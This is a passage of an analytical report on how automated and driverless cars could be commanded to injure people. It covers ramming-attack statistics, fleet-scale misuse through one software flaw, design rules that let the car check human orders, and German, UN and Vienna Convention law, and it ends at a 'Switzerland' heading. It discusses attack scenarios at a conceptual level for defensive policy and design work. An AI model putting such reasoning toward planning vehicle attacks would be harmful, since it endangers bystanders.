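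The history of hijacking gives some idea of how attackers might respond if they no longer faced any risk. None of the 225 people who hijacked airliners in 1968 and 1969 died in the attempt, and some received asylum. In 1972, 21 of 120 hijackers died, and hijackings then fell steeply. If the danger discouraged hijackers, removing it could encourage people who would like to ram a crowd but do not want to die or go to prison.

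The comparison is only suggestive, because American airports began to screen every passenger at about the same time, which also made hijacking harder. Many attackers also do not weigh risks in this way. Of the 27 recent attacks, eight had an ideological motive and eight involved reported mental health problems. A safer method would probably not matter to a man who drives into a crowd minutes after an argument. Distance matters more to someone who plans ahead, and perhaps most to someone who wants to kill a particular person and then carry on with his life.

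Distance also doesn't guarantee anonymity. An owner would normally command the car through an account in his name, and a company can record what each remote worker does. An intruder is more likely to stay unidentified, particularly if he acts from another country. Anonymity would be far more useful to a murderer with a private motive or a government that wants to deny involvement than to a terrorist who wants credit for an attack, like the man who flew an Islamic State flag from his pickup truck in New Orleans in January 2025.

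### Many cars, no drivers

An attack with ordinary vehicles needs a willing driver for each one. This does little to prevent single attacks, since nearly all attackers have acted alone, but it makes a coordinated attack with twenty vehicles difficult. The organiser would have to find twenty people prepared to kill and perhaps to die, any of whom might lose their nerve or talk to the police. Someone who could command self-driving cars directly would not need to recruit any drivers.

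Hessel (2021), in *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, told a German parliamentary hearing on driverless cars that a deception that works on one automated car may work on any number of them, in many places at once, because they perceive the world in much the same way. Human drivers perceive it individually, so someone who wants to deceive them has to do it in a particular place. Hessel also pointed to the risk of terrorism, citing the attacks in Berlin and Nice.

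He was writing about people who trick a car's sensors, but his reasoning also applies to commands. If one car accepts a harmful command because of a software flaw, every car with that software may accept it.

An attacker could make up for a driverless car's resistance to misuse by using many cars. The 270 attacks since 2013 killed or injured an average of 12 people each. For a rough calculation, suppose that a driverless car's own braking and steering prevented an invented nine-tenths of that harm, so that each misused car killed or injured an average of 1.2 people. A person misusing 100 such cars would then do as much harm as ten average attacks.

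This estimate doesn't account for the company's response to an attack. A fleet operator that noticed several cars behaving strangely could stop the rest remotely, which is not possible with twenty human drivers. The operator would need to notice quickly, and its stop command would have to keep working with an intruder in the system. Barriers also protect a crowd in the same way whether a person or a computer is driving. In Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rising Vehicle Ramming Threats Pose Ongoing Continuing Risk, New Report Warns* (2025), Jenkins says that deaths have not risen as fast as attacks, probably in part because public events are now better protected.

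### Forecasts since 2014

In 2014, before driverless taxis existed, the Strategic Issues Group in the FBI's intelligence directorate described self-driving cars as potential "lethal weapons" in a restricted report that the Guardian obtained. The group expected such cars to change what both police and criminals could do with a vehicle, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Fears Self-Driving Cars Could Become 'Lethal Weapons'*.

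The clearest example in the press coverage comes from ITPro's *FBI warns driverless cars could be used as "lethal weapons"*, which explains that criminals would find it easier to do things like fire guns from a car because they would no longer need their hands for driving. A rule against harmful commands would not prevent this, because the car could be following an ordinary command to drive while obeying every traffic law and avoiding every pedestrian.

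In February 2019, the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London helped to organise a more systematic exercise, a two-day workshop on crimes that artificial intelligence might make possible within about 15 years. The 31 participants included 14 academics, 10 people from government, defence and the police, and seven from private companies. Working in small groups, they rated each crime on four scales: the harm to victims, the benefit to the criminal (which for terrorists included causing terror), how feasible the crime was, and how hard it would be to prevent or defeat.

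On each scale, a group placed the crimes in a grid of 16 squares, with four in the middle column and only one at each end. The organisers averaged the groups' positions, standardised them and combined them in one score:

severity = min(feasibility + difficulty of defeat, harm + benefit)

The formula takes the lower of the two sums, so a crime gets a high score only if it is both likely to succeed and likely to do serious damage. A catastrophic crime that nobody could carry out, for example, would get a low score.

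The use of driverless vehicles as weapons ranked among the six most worrying of 18 crimes. The participants rated such attacks as very harmful and highly feasible, even though an attacker would have to get past the cars' safety systems, which takes more skill and organisation than driving a car into a crowd. They thought one person might carry out several attacks or coordinate many vehicles. But they considered these attacks relatively easy to defeat, because the barriers and traffic restrictions that stop ordinary vehicles would stop driverless ones too.

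The ranking shows what a varied group of informed people feared most in 2019, but it doesn't measure how probable an attack is. The grid forced each group to put some crimes near the top, so a crime could rank highly even if the participants thought all of them unlikely. Fully driverless cars were also not yet in general use, so the participants had to guess how well the safety systems would work.

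### The record so far

The vehicle attacks documented in the 2025 studies all had a human at the controls. Rodde and Olmstead point to electric cars and apps for renting other people's vehicles as new tools in recent attacks, but do not mention driverless cars. Jenkins and Butterworth record no driverless vehicle in any of their cases. The FBI report, the London workshop and Hessel's statement, by contrast, warned about what might happen later.

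None of these works reports anyone deliberately ordering a driverless car to injure a person, though that does not prove it has never happened. Jenkins and Butterworth leave out attacks on people the attacker knew, so their count would miss an owner who ordered his car to hit a former partner. A harmful command might also look like a software fault at first, and investigators could tell the difference only if the car or the company had kept a reliable record of who gave each command.

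## Which rules would stop a car from obeying a harmful command?

A record of who gave each command helps investigators after an injury. To prevent the injury, the car's software has to reject the command without information about what the person giving it intends.

Three example orders can test any proposed rule. An owner tells his empty car to run down his former wife. A passenger tells a robotaxi to push through people who have surrounded it. A remote worker tells a stopped car to follow a path he believes is clear, but a man is lying on it. The worker means no harm, and the passenger may only want to escape, but either order could injure someone as badly as the owner's.

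### Asimov's ordering

The best-known rule comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction. *The biggest ethical dilemma with driverless cars* (Buchanan, 2015) sets out his three laws for robots. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

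Because obedience ranks below not harming people, the car would refuse to run down the former wife. The passenger's order is harder to resolve because the same law forbids both injuring people and allowing them to come to harm. Pushing people aside with the car would injure them, but if they are breaking the windows, staying put may allow the passenger to come to harm. The ranking would not protect against the remote worker's mistake if the car also detects a clear path, because it would then detect no conflict between obeying him and avoiding harm.

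When every option injures someone, Asimov's law against injuring people rules them all out and gives no way to choose. Buchanan points out that Asimov never addressed the crash dilemma. Asimov later added a law that overrides the others and forbids harming humanity or allowing it to come to harm. In a car, this law would weaken the protection against harmful commands, because an official who wanted somebody dead could claim that the death would benefit humanity.

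Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, rewrote the laws for cars. They replaced harm with collision because they doubted that a car could predict injuries. Its sensors may not even show how a pedestrian is standing. Under their rules, the car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding that vehicle would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding that object would break either of the first two rules. They also dropped the duty to prevent harm through inaction, so a car following their rules would refuse to push through the crowd.

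In the software, each rule is a constraint that a planned path must satisfy. If no path satisfies every constraint, the planner replaces each constraint with a large penalty for breaking it and takes the path with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1,000,000 for hitting a pedestrian, 10,000 for a vehicle and 100 for an object. A car that must hit either a pedestrian or a parked van hits the van. If it must hit one of two pedestrians, both paths carry the same large penalty, and a small penalty for sharp steering could decide who is hurt. The rewritten rules therefore settle more cases than Asimov's, but they offer no principled way to choose when only people are at risk.

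They also leave out obedience. Gerdes and Thornton noted that every autonomous vehicle they knew of had a "big red button" that returned control to the driver, which puts human authority above the car's duty not to hit anyone. They asked whether a car that predicts an imminent collision should hand over control at all, and left the question open. The car can see in every direction and probably sees better in the dark, but the human is better at interpreting what is there. Some commercial aircraft have given final authority to the pilot, and others to the automation. The answer is clearer for harmful commands, because a button that returns full control lets the occupant run someone over deliberately.

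### Authority only to stop

Designers could also let people stop the car but not control its movement in any other way. This would rule out all three test orders, along with any useful order to move. A car that had stopped for an empty bag would stay there until its software no longer treated the bag as an obstacle or someone towed the car away.

Driverless cars already get stuck like this. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a woman who waited behind two Waymo cars at an intersection for 50 minutes and finally called the police. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that around a dozen Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, some until their batteries ran out. Nobody reported an injury, but the city's mayor complained that the cars had blocked key streets,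 in a letter quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026).

An order to stop can itself be harmful. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* mentions an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, that stopped under a railway crossing gate, just short of the tracks, before a train sped past. Anyone able to stop an occupied car on the tracks could kill the people inside without ordering it to hit anything.

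One remedy is to make "stop" mean "find a safe place and stop", so that the car clears the tracks first. That rule would have been disastrous in San Francisco in 2023, when the Cruise taxi dragged the woman while pulling over to a supposedly safer place. If someone calls out because a person is under the wheels, the car should halt where it is. A reasonable compromise is for the car to halt on the spot at low speed or after any impact, and to look for a safer place only on railway tracks or in fast traffic. This doesn't settle what a car should do when it has just hit someone on a motorway, where either stopping or moving on could kill.

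### The human proposes and the car checks

A more flexible design lets a person propose a manoeuvre, but the car checks it against its own sensor data and keeps collision avoidance on throughout. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) is compatible with this design. It allows the car to have a human interpret the scene and recommend a manoeuvre where traffic law calls for judgement, for example on whether a double-parked vehicle counts as an obstruction.

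The standard ISO 39003 has a term for the test the car would apply. ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023) defines a driving action policy as an algorithmic statement that must be true before the car takes an action. A simple version might look like this:

```
policy(path):
    for each moment on the path:
        for each object now detected or recently lost from view:
            if the object might be a person
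               and the gap to it is below the safe gap:
                return FALSE
    return TRUE

when a human proposes a path:
    if policy(path) is TRUE: start driving along it
    else: refuse, stay put and log the proposal

many times a second while moving:
    if policy(rest of path) is FALSE:
        take a path that passes, or brake as hard as possible
```

Under the policy, the result does not depend on who gave the order or why, including their rank or the urgency of the situation. Braking is always allowed, because in an unavoidable collision every path would fail the test and the car would otherwise have no permitted action.

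| Order | What the sensors detect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run down the former wife | A pedestrian in the path | The car refuses |
| Push through the crowd | People closer than the safe gap | The car waits until a gap opens |
| Follow the worker's path | A man lying on it | The car refuses and can show the worker why |
| Follow the worker's path | Nothing, because the man is out of view | The car drives over him |

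The owner could hide his intent by ordering an ordinary trip to the street where his former wife lives. The car would accept the trip but still brake if she stepped in front of it, so it would not need to detect his intent.

The man on the road is in danger only if the worker and the sensors both miss him. If the worker misses 2% of people lying in a path, the sensors miss 1%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss one person in 5,000. But the worker usually sees the scene through the car's own cameras, so darkness or a dirty lens can make both miss him. If the worker misses half of the people the sensors miss, the figure rises to one in 200. These rates are invented, but they show why the worker should have some view that the car's software does not rely on.

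The ISO standard does not specify what companies' policies must forbid, so a manufacturer could choose a safe gap of two metres or two centimetres. It applies only to Level 5 vehicles, sets no requirements for the outcome of ethical decisions, and lets companies certify themselves.

### When the car is wrong about the obstacle

The check has a serious drawback. If the car misidentifies an empty bag as a person, it will also reject a remote worker's correct instruction to drive on.

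The car could instead treat the worker's answer as evidence. Suppose it puts the chance that the object is a person at 1%. An honest worker recognises 99% of bags correctly and mistakes 2% of people for bags. If he answers "bag", the chance that the object is a person becomes:

(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0002

That is about one in 4,900. If the car had started with a 50% chance that a person was there, the same answer would leave a chance of about one in 50. A car that drove on only when the chance was below one in 1,000 would accept his correction in the first case and reject it in the second, when its sensors strongly suggested a person.

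This works only if the worker is honest. A malicious worker can answer "bag" whatever he sees, and he can wait until he knows that the object is a person. The car would do better to go round the object where there is room, or to creep closer for a better view. At 5 km/h it can stop within about 12 centimetres once it brakes. It should still not drive over the object, because even a slow car can severely injure someone lying in the road.

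Simulations by Gerdes and Thornton suggest which limits a person could safely relax. Their simulated car came up behind an obstacle that blocked its lane. When they made the lane markings absolute constraints, the car stopped and became part of the obstruction. When they only penalized crossing the markings, it could pass on the left or use the shoulder, still under a strict rule against hitting other vehicles. A remote worker could be allowed to lower the penalty for crossing a line but not to change the rule against collisions. The worker could then free a car from a blocked lane, but not a car that had stopped because it wrongly detected a person ahead.

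On balance, the check seems worth having, because wrongly obeying an order can kill someone, while wrongly refusing one usually means a delay and perhaps a tow truck. But refusing can also be deadly if the car is standing on a railway line and mistakenly detects a person ahead. Passengers must then be able to open the doors and get out, regardless of what the software detects.

### The German Ethics Commission's rules

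The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wrote twenty rules, several of which are relevant to harmful commands, though none is specifically about them.

Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents. It prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. An owner's order to run down a particular woman selects a victim by who she is. The rule does not strictly apply to that order, because no accident is unavoidable when the owner gives it. But it would make little sense to forbid choosing a victim when somebody must be hurt and allow it when nobody has to be.

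This rule is harder to apply to the passenger surrounded by a crowd. The Commission refused to require people in a car to sacrifice themselves for others, so she need not put the crowd's safety before her own. But she may not escape at the expense of an onlooker on the pavement, who has no part in the conflict. The rule is less clear about the people hammering on the windows. They are certainly involved, but not in the ordinary traffic risks the Commission had in mind.

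Rules 13 and 14 deal with manipulation. Under rule 13, connecting all vehicles to a central control system is ethically questionable unless the system can reliably rule out total surveillance and manipulation of the vehicles. Rule 14 allows automated driving only if conceivable attacks would not do enough harm to "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". These rules help an authority decide what to license, and they give it a strong reason not to license any channel that could command every car in a country. They do little to protect the former wife, because a single murder by a car's owner would hardly shatter confidence in road transport. A regulator who relied on rule 14 alone could ignore it.

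Rule 16 requires that it always be clear whether the person or the system is in control, and calls for a stored record of how responsibility is divided. After the remote worker's mistake, such a record could show whether he had proposed the path and whether the car had checked it. Christoph Lütge, a member of the Commission, said in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that a black box should document every journey, because responsibility can pass back and forth between driver and car.

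Under rule 19, a car in an emergency must reach a safe condition without human help, so an intruder cannot keep it moving by jamming the radio link or impersonating the person who is supposed to stop it. The Commission wanted a harmonised definition of a safe condition, and the Cruise taxi shows why one is necessary. A car standing still in an angry crowd may also put the people inside at risk while being safe for everyone else.

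### Gerdes's duty-of-care test

J. Christian Gerdes later developed a different test with D'Amato and colleagues, including engineers at Ford. It is based on the duty of care in American law. Gerdes explains in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* that this duty requires drivers to act reasonably, keep a lookout and control their speed and movement.

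Under the test's basic principle, the car owes this duty to each road user separately and may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another. It may break a specific traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would cause greater harm, and the unlawful manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else.

To apply this, the planner keeps track of three distances around the car. Other road users inside the widest distance may force the car to brake uncomfortably. The second is the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care, which depends on speed, road surface and who is nearby. The innermost is contact plus a margin for sensor uncertainty. The planner may never intentionally choose a path that brings someone inside the duty-of-care distance. If a person comes inside it, for example by stepping into the road, that person becomes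 the "imminent hazard", and the car must try to restore the distance without involving anyone else.

D'Amato and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who steps out in front of a self-driving car on a road with a double yellow line. If the opposite lane is empty, the car may cross the line to avoid her and then return to its lane. If another vehicle is coming, the self-driving car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even if it hits her.

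Goodall's formula could give a different answer. Suppose braking in the lane means a certain collision of severity 4 with the pedestrian, and swerving means a 20% chance of a collision of severity 9 with the oncoming car. Multiplying probability by severity gives 4 for braking and 1.8 for swerving, so Goodall's car would swerve, while Gerdes's would brake. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes said that nobody could do such a calculation reliably in an instant, and that people who obey the rules should not have to fear that a car will draw them into someone else's accident. D'Amato and colleagues accept that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome.

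Under the test, the car must refuse the order to run down the former wife. The test would even stop the owner from frightening her with a near miss, because the car may not deliberately come within the duty-of-care distance. It is also more helpful in the case of the crowd than a rule that the car must stand still whenever someone is close. The attackers have breached their own duty to the car. The car must still do its best not to hit them, but it may move away to restore the distance. If they are all in front and the road behind is clear, it can reverse.

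Whether this rule protects the man on the worker's path depends on what the sensors detect, as with any rule of this kind. But D'Amato and colleagues add that if the car has predicted a collision and then loses track of the hazard, it must assume the hazard is still there. Read broadly, this instruction would have kept the Cruise taxi still after the woman disappeared from its lidar's view.

One objection is that the person who created the conflict bears most of the remaining risk, even when that person is a child. The girl in Santa Monica ran into the road, but few people would say that she failed in a duty. The best answer is that the car must still do everything it can to protect her, and that the only alternative is to endanger someone who did nothing to create the conflict.

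Developers also have to use judgement in setting the distances. Suppose a car could avoid a pedestrian by swerving, but would pass 1.2 metres from an oncoming cyclist. If the developer has set the duty-of-care distance at 1 metre, the car may swerve. If the distance is 1.5 metres, it has to brake in its lane and may hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious setting can remove ways of avoiding a collision.

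### Commands that look harmless

Checking a car's path cannot detect every harmful command. An owner could send a car to an isolated address where someone is waiting to attack the passenger, and the car would still avoid every pedestrian on the way. Detecting such commands requires checks on the people involved.

The car can check that an order comes from an authorised account, which helps against intruders but not against an owner or employee who means harm. A company can also require a second worker to approve unusual orders. If one worker in 1,000 were malicious and the company picked the second worker at random, both would be malicious in only about one pair in a million. But if the second worker approves 95% of requests without looking, about 95% of a malicious worker's orders will still get through. A second approval takes time, so it suits a stationary car but is useless in an emergency.

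Records and criminal penalties can deter people who expect investigators to identify them. The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2021), illustrates the need for records with the "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl named Molly as she crosses the road alone, and nobody sees it happen. In a survey it describes, people felt strongly that the car should stop, call the police and record the scene. Footage alone would not reveal a harmful command, so the record should also include recent commands, the accounts that sent them and the car's response. It should be stored where the sender cannot delete it.

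Such records conflict with the Commission's concern about surveillance, because a log of every command also shows where people go. A company could delete the log after a few days unless there has been a crash or a complaint. Penalties may deter an employee with a grudge, but they will not deter someone who works for a hostile government or does not care about being caught.

### A passenger trapped by attackers

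In January 2026 a man stopped in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco, screamed at its three passengers, punched the windows and tried to lift the car. Griffith reports that the man said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Waymo's support staff told the passengers they would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby, and the software did not let a rider take the wheel. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man. He moved away and the car drove off.

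Barmann describes a case from May in which two vandals shattered the windscreen while a passenger, Sherman Watson, sat in the front. For about ten minutes, he could not sound the horn or get Waymo to move the car.

SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should try to get away even if it might hit the attacker or a pedestrian. There are good reasons to let it. A taxi driver would probably have driven off, and the law often excuses people who use necessary force to save themselves. If a car always stops for people, anyone can easily trap its passengers, and more people will learn this as robotaxis spread.

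D'Amato and colleagues list what a defendant must show to claim necessity in Florida. He must reasonably have believed there was an emergency that he did not intentionally cause, and it must have threatened significant harm that was real and imminent. He must also have had no other reasonable way out, and the harm he avoided must outweigh the harm he did. The January passengers could have met most of these conditions, but the locked doors held, so a jury might decide that they could reasonably have waited. Watson would have had a better case because the windscreen was breaking in front of him.

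A car would have to accept or reject the passenger's claim during the attack, without a jury's chance to hear witnesses and study the footage. It cannot reliably tell attackers from protesters, onlookers or people trying to help. Someone who wanted to drive a robotaxi into a crowd could get in, wait until people stood in front of it and report an attack. An exception for genuine emergencies would therefore give that passenger the override that the other rules are meant to deny.

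Having no driver may even help. Griffith also spoke to Anders Sorman-Nilsson, who was riding in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five men on e-bikes surrounded it. He felt safe inside and thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

The ban on hitting people should probably stay, but passengers need more help than the January riders and Watson received. A car could sound its horn, call the police and keep looking for a way out, including in reverse, that touches nobody. A remote worker could propose such a path, and the car would check it like any other. These measures would not guarantee escape from a determined group that blocked every side, and a passenger may be badly hurt because her car would not push through. That risk has to be weighed against the harm to people who would be hurt if any passenger could order a car to push through.

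### Police orders

Most police orders need no exception, because an officer can propose that a car pull over, clear a junction or avoid a street, and the car can do so with collision avoidance on. The power to order a stop would sometimes help the passenger too. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Elliot Slade recounts how his car drove through construction zone cones and sped up, with police following. An order to stop would still need protection against impostors.

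An order to hit someone, such as a gunman firing at a crowd, is different. If the police may lawfully shoot the gunman and an empty robotaxi is closer than any officer, forbidding them to use the car can seem arbitrary. Stopping him a few seconds sooner might save several lives.

But the car could obey only if its software had a function for steering at a chosen person. Every car with that software would have the function, so an intruder who stole an officer's credentials could use a whole fleet as weapons against anybody. The car might also confuse the gunman with someone running away from him. Such emergencies are rare, and police who need to ram an attacker can drive an ordinary vehicle, so the exception would add little.

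### The 2006 ruling on hijacked aircraft

On 15 February 2006, in a ruling on the Aviation Security Act, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected shooting down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. According to the Ethics Commission's summary, the court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because that would reduce those sacrificed to mere instruments.

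If an intruder seized a robotaxi with a sleeping passenger inside and drove it towards a crowded square, an official could order the car into a concrete wall, which would probably kill the passenger. The Court's reasoning would forbid that order. It offers the gunman less protection because he is not an innocent person whom the police would be sacrificing for others.

The Commission acknowledged that constitutional lawyers and philosophers dispute the Court's position. Critics can argue that the passengers on a hijacked airliner will die within minutes anyway, so shooting it down shortens their lives only slightly and may save thousands of people. That argument is weaker for a car, because someone inside a vehicle that hits a crowd will often survive. But a critic who counts only lives could still favour hitting the wall if 20 people were standing in the square.

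The Commission thought that software that minimises casualties could be compatible with the ruling, despite first appearances, if it reduced the risk to every road user equally and nobody knew in advance who the victims would be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few people. Lütge made the same distinction when he told TUM that the hijacked aircraft contains real people whom the authorities can identify, while a programmer writes a general rule without knowing whom it will affect. He added that the number of people hurt is not the only consideration, and that a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several.

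An official who orders the robotaxi into the wall, like a minister who orders the aircraft shot down, knows which vehicle the order will affect and who is in it. On this reasoning, a live command to sacrifice someone is harder to justify than a general crash policy that might lead to the same death.

The Commission could not agree on what to do when several people are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible. It thought it reasonable to choose the course that would kill the fewest people, but asked for further study. The robotaxi's passenger does not clearly belong in this category, because the people in the square face the greater danger and the official would be shifting it to her. If an order to stop can still reach the car, the official can protect both her and the people in the square. The engineers' first task is to make sure that an intruder cannot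 block that order.

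## What does the law say about overriding an automated car?

An engineer can build a car that rejects dangerous orders, but the law might require it to obey the person in charge. Traffic law was written for human drivers, who must control their vehicles and are responsible for what they do with them. Legislators have to decide whether a human must be able to override an automated car, whether the car may refuse an order, and who is responsible when someone orders it to hurt a person.

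### The Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are parties to the Convention, but the United States is not.

An amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic that took effect in March 2016 covers systems that influence how a vehicle drives, such as automatic lane keeping. These systems are compatible with the driver's duty of control if they meet international technical rules for vehicles, such as the UN's, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The Convention therefore doesn't require an override in every car. If a UN regulation lets software resist the driver, a car that follows it also satisfies the Convention.

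Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, covers cars with no driver. A car meets the requirement to have a driver while an automated driving system is driving it, provided the system complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on how such cars may operate. The article applies only within the country whose rules the car follows. It mentions neither overrides nor liability, so each country has to settle those for itself.

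### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 cars that keep their lane and their distance on motorways while the driver looks away. The driver can override the system by turning the wheel firmly enough or by braking harder than the software does. The driver may also override it with the accelerator, but not in a way that makes the system break the regulation's other requirements.

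The regulation makes an exception for crashes. If the system detects that the driver's input to any control is creating an imminent risk of collision, it may weaken or suppress that input. During an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking for a stationary lorry, it may also wait until the danger has passed before it switches off. If a driver jerks the wheel towards a motorcyclist in the next lane, the car could therefore hold its course.

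Because the regulation uses the word "may", each manufacturer can decide whether its car suppresses the dangerous input, and cars that do and cars that don't can pass the same approval. The exception also applies only while the system is on, so someone who plans to run over a motorcyclist can switch it off first and drive the car himself.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

A much broader regulation is coming. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved rules for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. They cover cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that manufacturers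 will have to provide evidence that a system "poses no unreasonable risk", and that the car must store safety-relevant data.

The regulation has passed a vote but is still a draft as of December 2026. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months, until the end of January 2027, to object to the regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. Even after adoption, it will not apply in a country that has objected or has declined to apply it.

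Governments were already proposing changes in October 2026, including to a clause about users who ask the car to switch off its automated driving system. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council warned that readers could take this clause to mean the car must begin a handover whenever the user asks. They want a car that relies on a person in reserve to begin the handover only if it determines that the person is available to drive. The car would release control gradually and could take it back if the person was not driving safely. If the person was still not ready when the time ran out, the car would cancel the handover.

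To count as ready, the person would have to be in a position to use the controls, look at the areas that matter for driving and respond properly to the handover. These tests would stop a sleepy passenger or a child because they detect people who are unfit to drive. But someone who intends murder may be fit to drive. He could pass the tests by sitting upright, watching the road and steering smoothly, then drive at a pedestrian once the handover is complete.

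The draft is vaguer about commands from outside the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* notes that the draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, which disables the system's features until somebody lifts the order. Among the faults the United Kingdom listed is that the draft has no provision for recording remote termination. If that is right, an intruder could immobilise a fleet without leaving a trace in the records that the regulation requires.

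GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which a system receiving remote help with a tactical decision still performs the whole driving task. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, already makes this binding in the European Union. DGITM (2024), a French government transport directorate, quotes the regulation's definition of a remote operator, who may act only if it is safe and may not drive the vehicle. The automated driving system must keep driving. Since crash avoidance is part of driving, the operator should not be able to switch it off and steer into somebody. But the definition doesn't cover what the car must do if her instruction conflicts with what its sensors detect.

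### Germany: cars with a driver

The German Road Traffic Act has separate rules for cars with and without a driver. For cars with a driver, section 1a says the driver must be able to override the system manually or deactivate it at any time, according to Haufe's *§§ 1*, a legal publisher's edition of the Act. Whoever switches the system on and uses it is still legally the driver, even while the software steers. Section 1b lets him turn his attention away from the traffic, but he must stay alert enough to take over immediately if the system prompts him to or if conditions are obviously no longer suitable for it.

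Germany's requirement that drivers be able to override the car "at any time" seems to conflict with UN Regulation 157, which lets a car suppress the driver's steering just before a collision. The German provision does not expressly resolve the conflict, but it requires automated systems to comply with the international rules that apply in Germany or to have European approval, so a court would probably allow what Regulation 157 allows. Until a court decides, a manufacturer whose car suppresses the driver's steering in Germany runs some legal risk.

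### Germany: cars without a driver

In 2021 the German parliament added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act, which allow driverless cars in approved operating areas. Section 1e requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and put human life first. If every option endangers someone's life, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. This ban follows the Ethics Commission's rule 9.

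No human has to approve these decisions. Section 1e requires the car to drive without constant monitoring by the technical supervisor, who mainly steps in when the car cannot continue. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor lets the car carry out the manoeuvre if it does not endanger traffic. She can also specify a different one, and she can deactivate the system at any time.

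Section 1e also requires the car to check any manoeuvre she specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger other road users or bystanders, the car must not carry it out and must go into a minimal risk condition instead. The law therefore requires the design in which a human proposes and the car checks. The exception in Regulation 157 does not impose such a duty.

An implementing regulation, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), amended by a law of May 2026, sets out the details. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers nobody. If it could save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it may not protect those people less than its occupants. A car with an ethical knob set above 0.5 would break this rule. A knob that stopped at 0.5 might be lawful,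 since the rule does not expressly forbid a car to protect other people more than its occupants.

Under the regulation, the owner must prove that a human supervisor can deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres at all times throughout the operating area. Patchy radio coverage could make this impossible to prove. The authority must withdraw its permission if this supervision is no longer guaranteed. The supervisor needs a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, training from the manufacturer and a suitable driving licence. The authority also checks the supervisor's criminal and driving records. These checks can exclude someone with a history of violence, but not a first-time offender or an employee threatened by a criminal.

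After the car enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must find out why before she lets it continue. A car without conventional controls can leave that condition only if she initiates the change. If the stationary car endangers traffic, somebody must remove it immediately, and she investigates afterwards using the stored data.

These rules might not have kept the Cruise taxi in San Francisco from moving. Under German law, the car would still have been entering a minimal risk condition when it pulled over, so the rule about leaving one would not have applied. The general duty to detect people and avoid endangering them would have applied, but the car had not detected the woman underneath it.

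The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr allows manual driving by handheld remote control only at walking pace and from at most 6 metres away. To drive the car any faster, a person has to sit in it. Anyone who misused the remote control would have to stand near the car in view of witnesses, and most people could step out of the car's way.

Remote driving from a control station falls under a separate ordinance, which took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial. The person at the station counts as the car's driver, unlike a technical supervisor.

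| Person | What German law lets the person do | Must the car check the command for danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of a Level 3 car | Override or deactivate the system at any time | No, but UN Regulation 157 permits it to resist |
| Technical supervisor | Release a manoeuvre the car proposed | The car planned the manoeuvre, and the supervisor checks it |
| Technical supervisor | Specify a manoeuvre | Yes, and it must refuse if the manoeuvre endangers people |
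| Person within 6 metres | Drive manually at walking pace | The clause on manual driving does not require it |

### Switzerland

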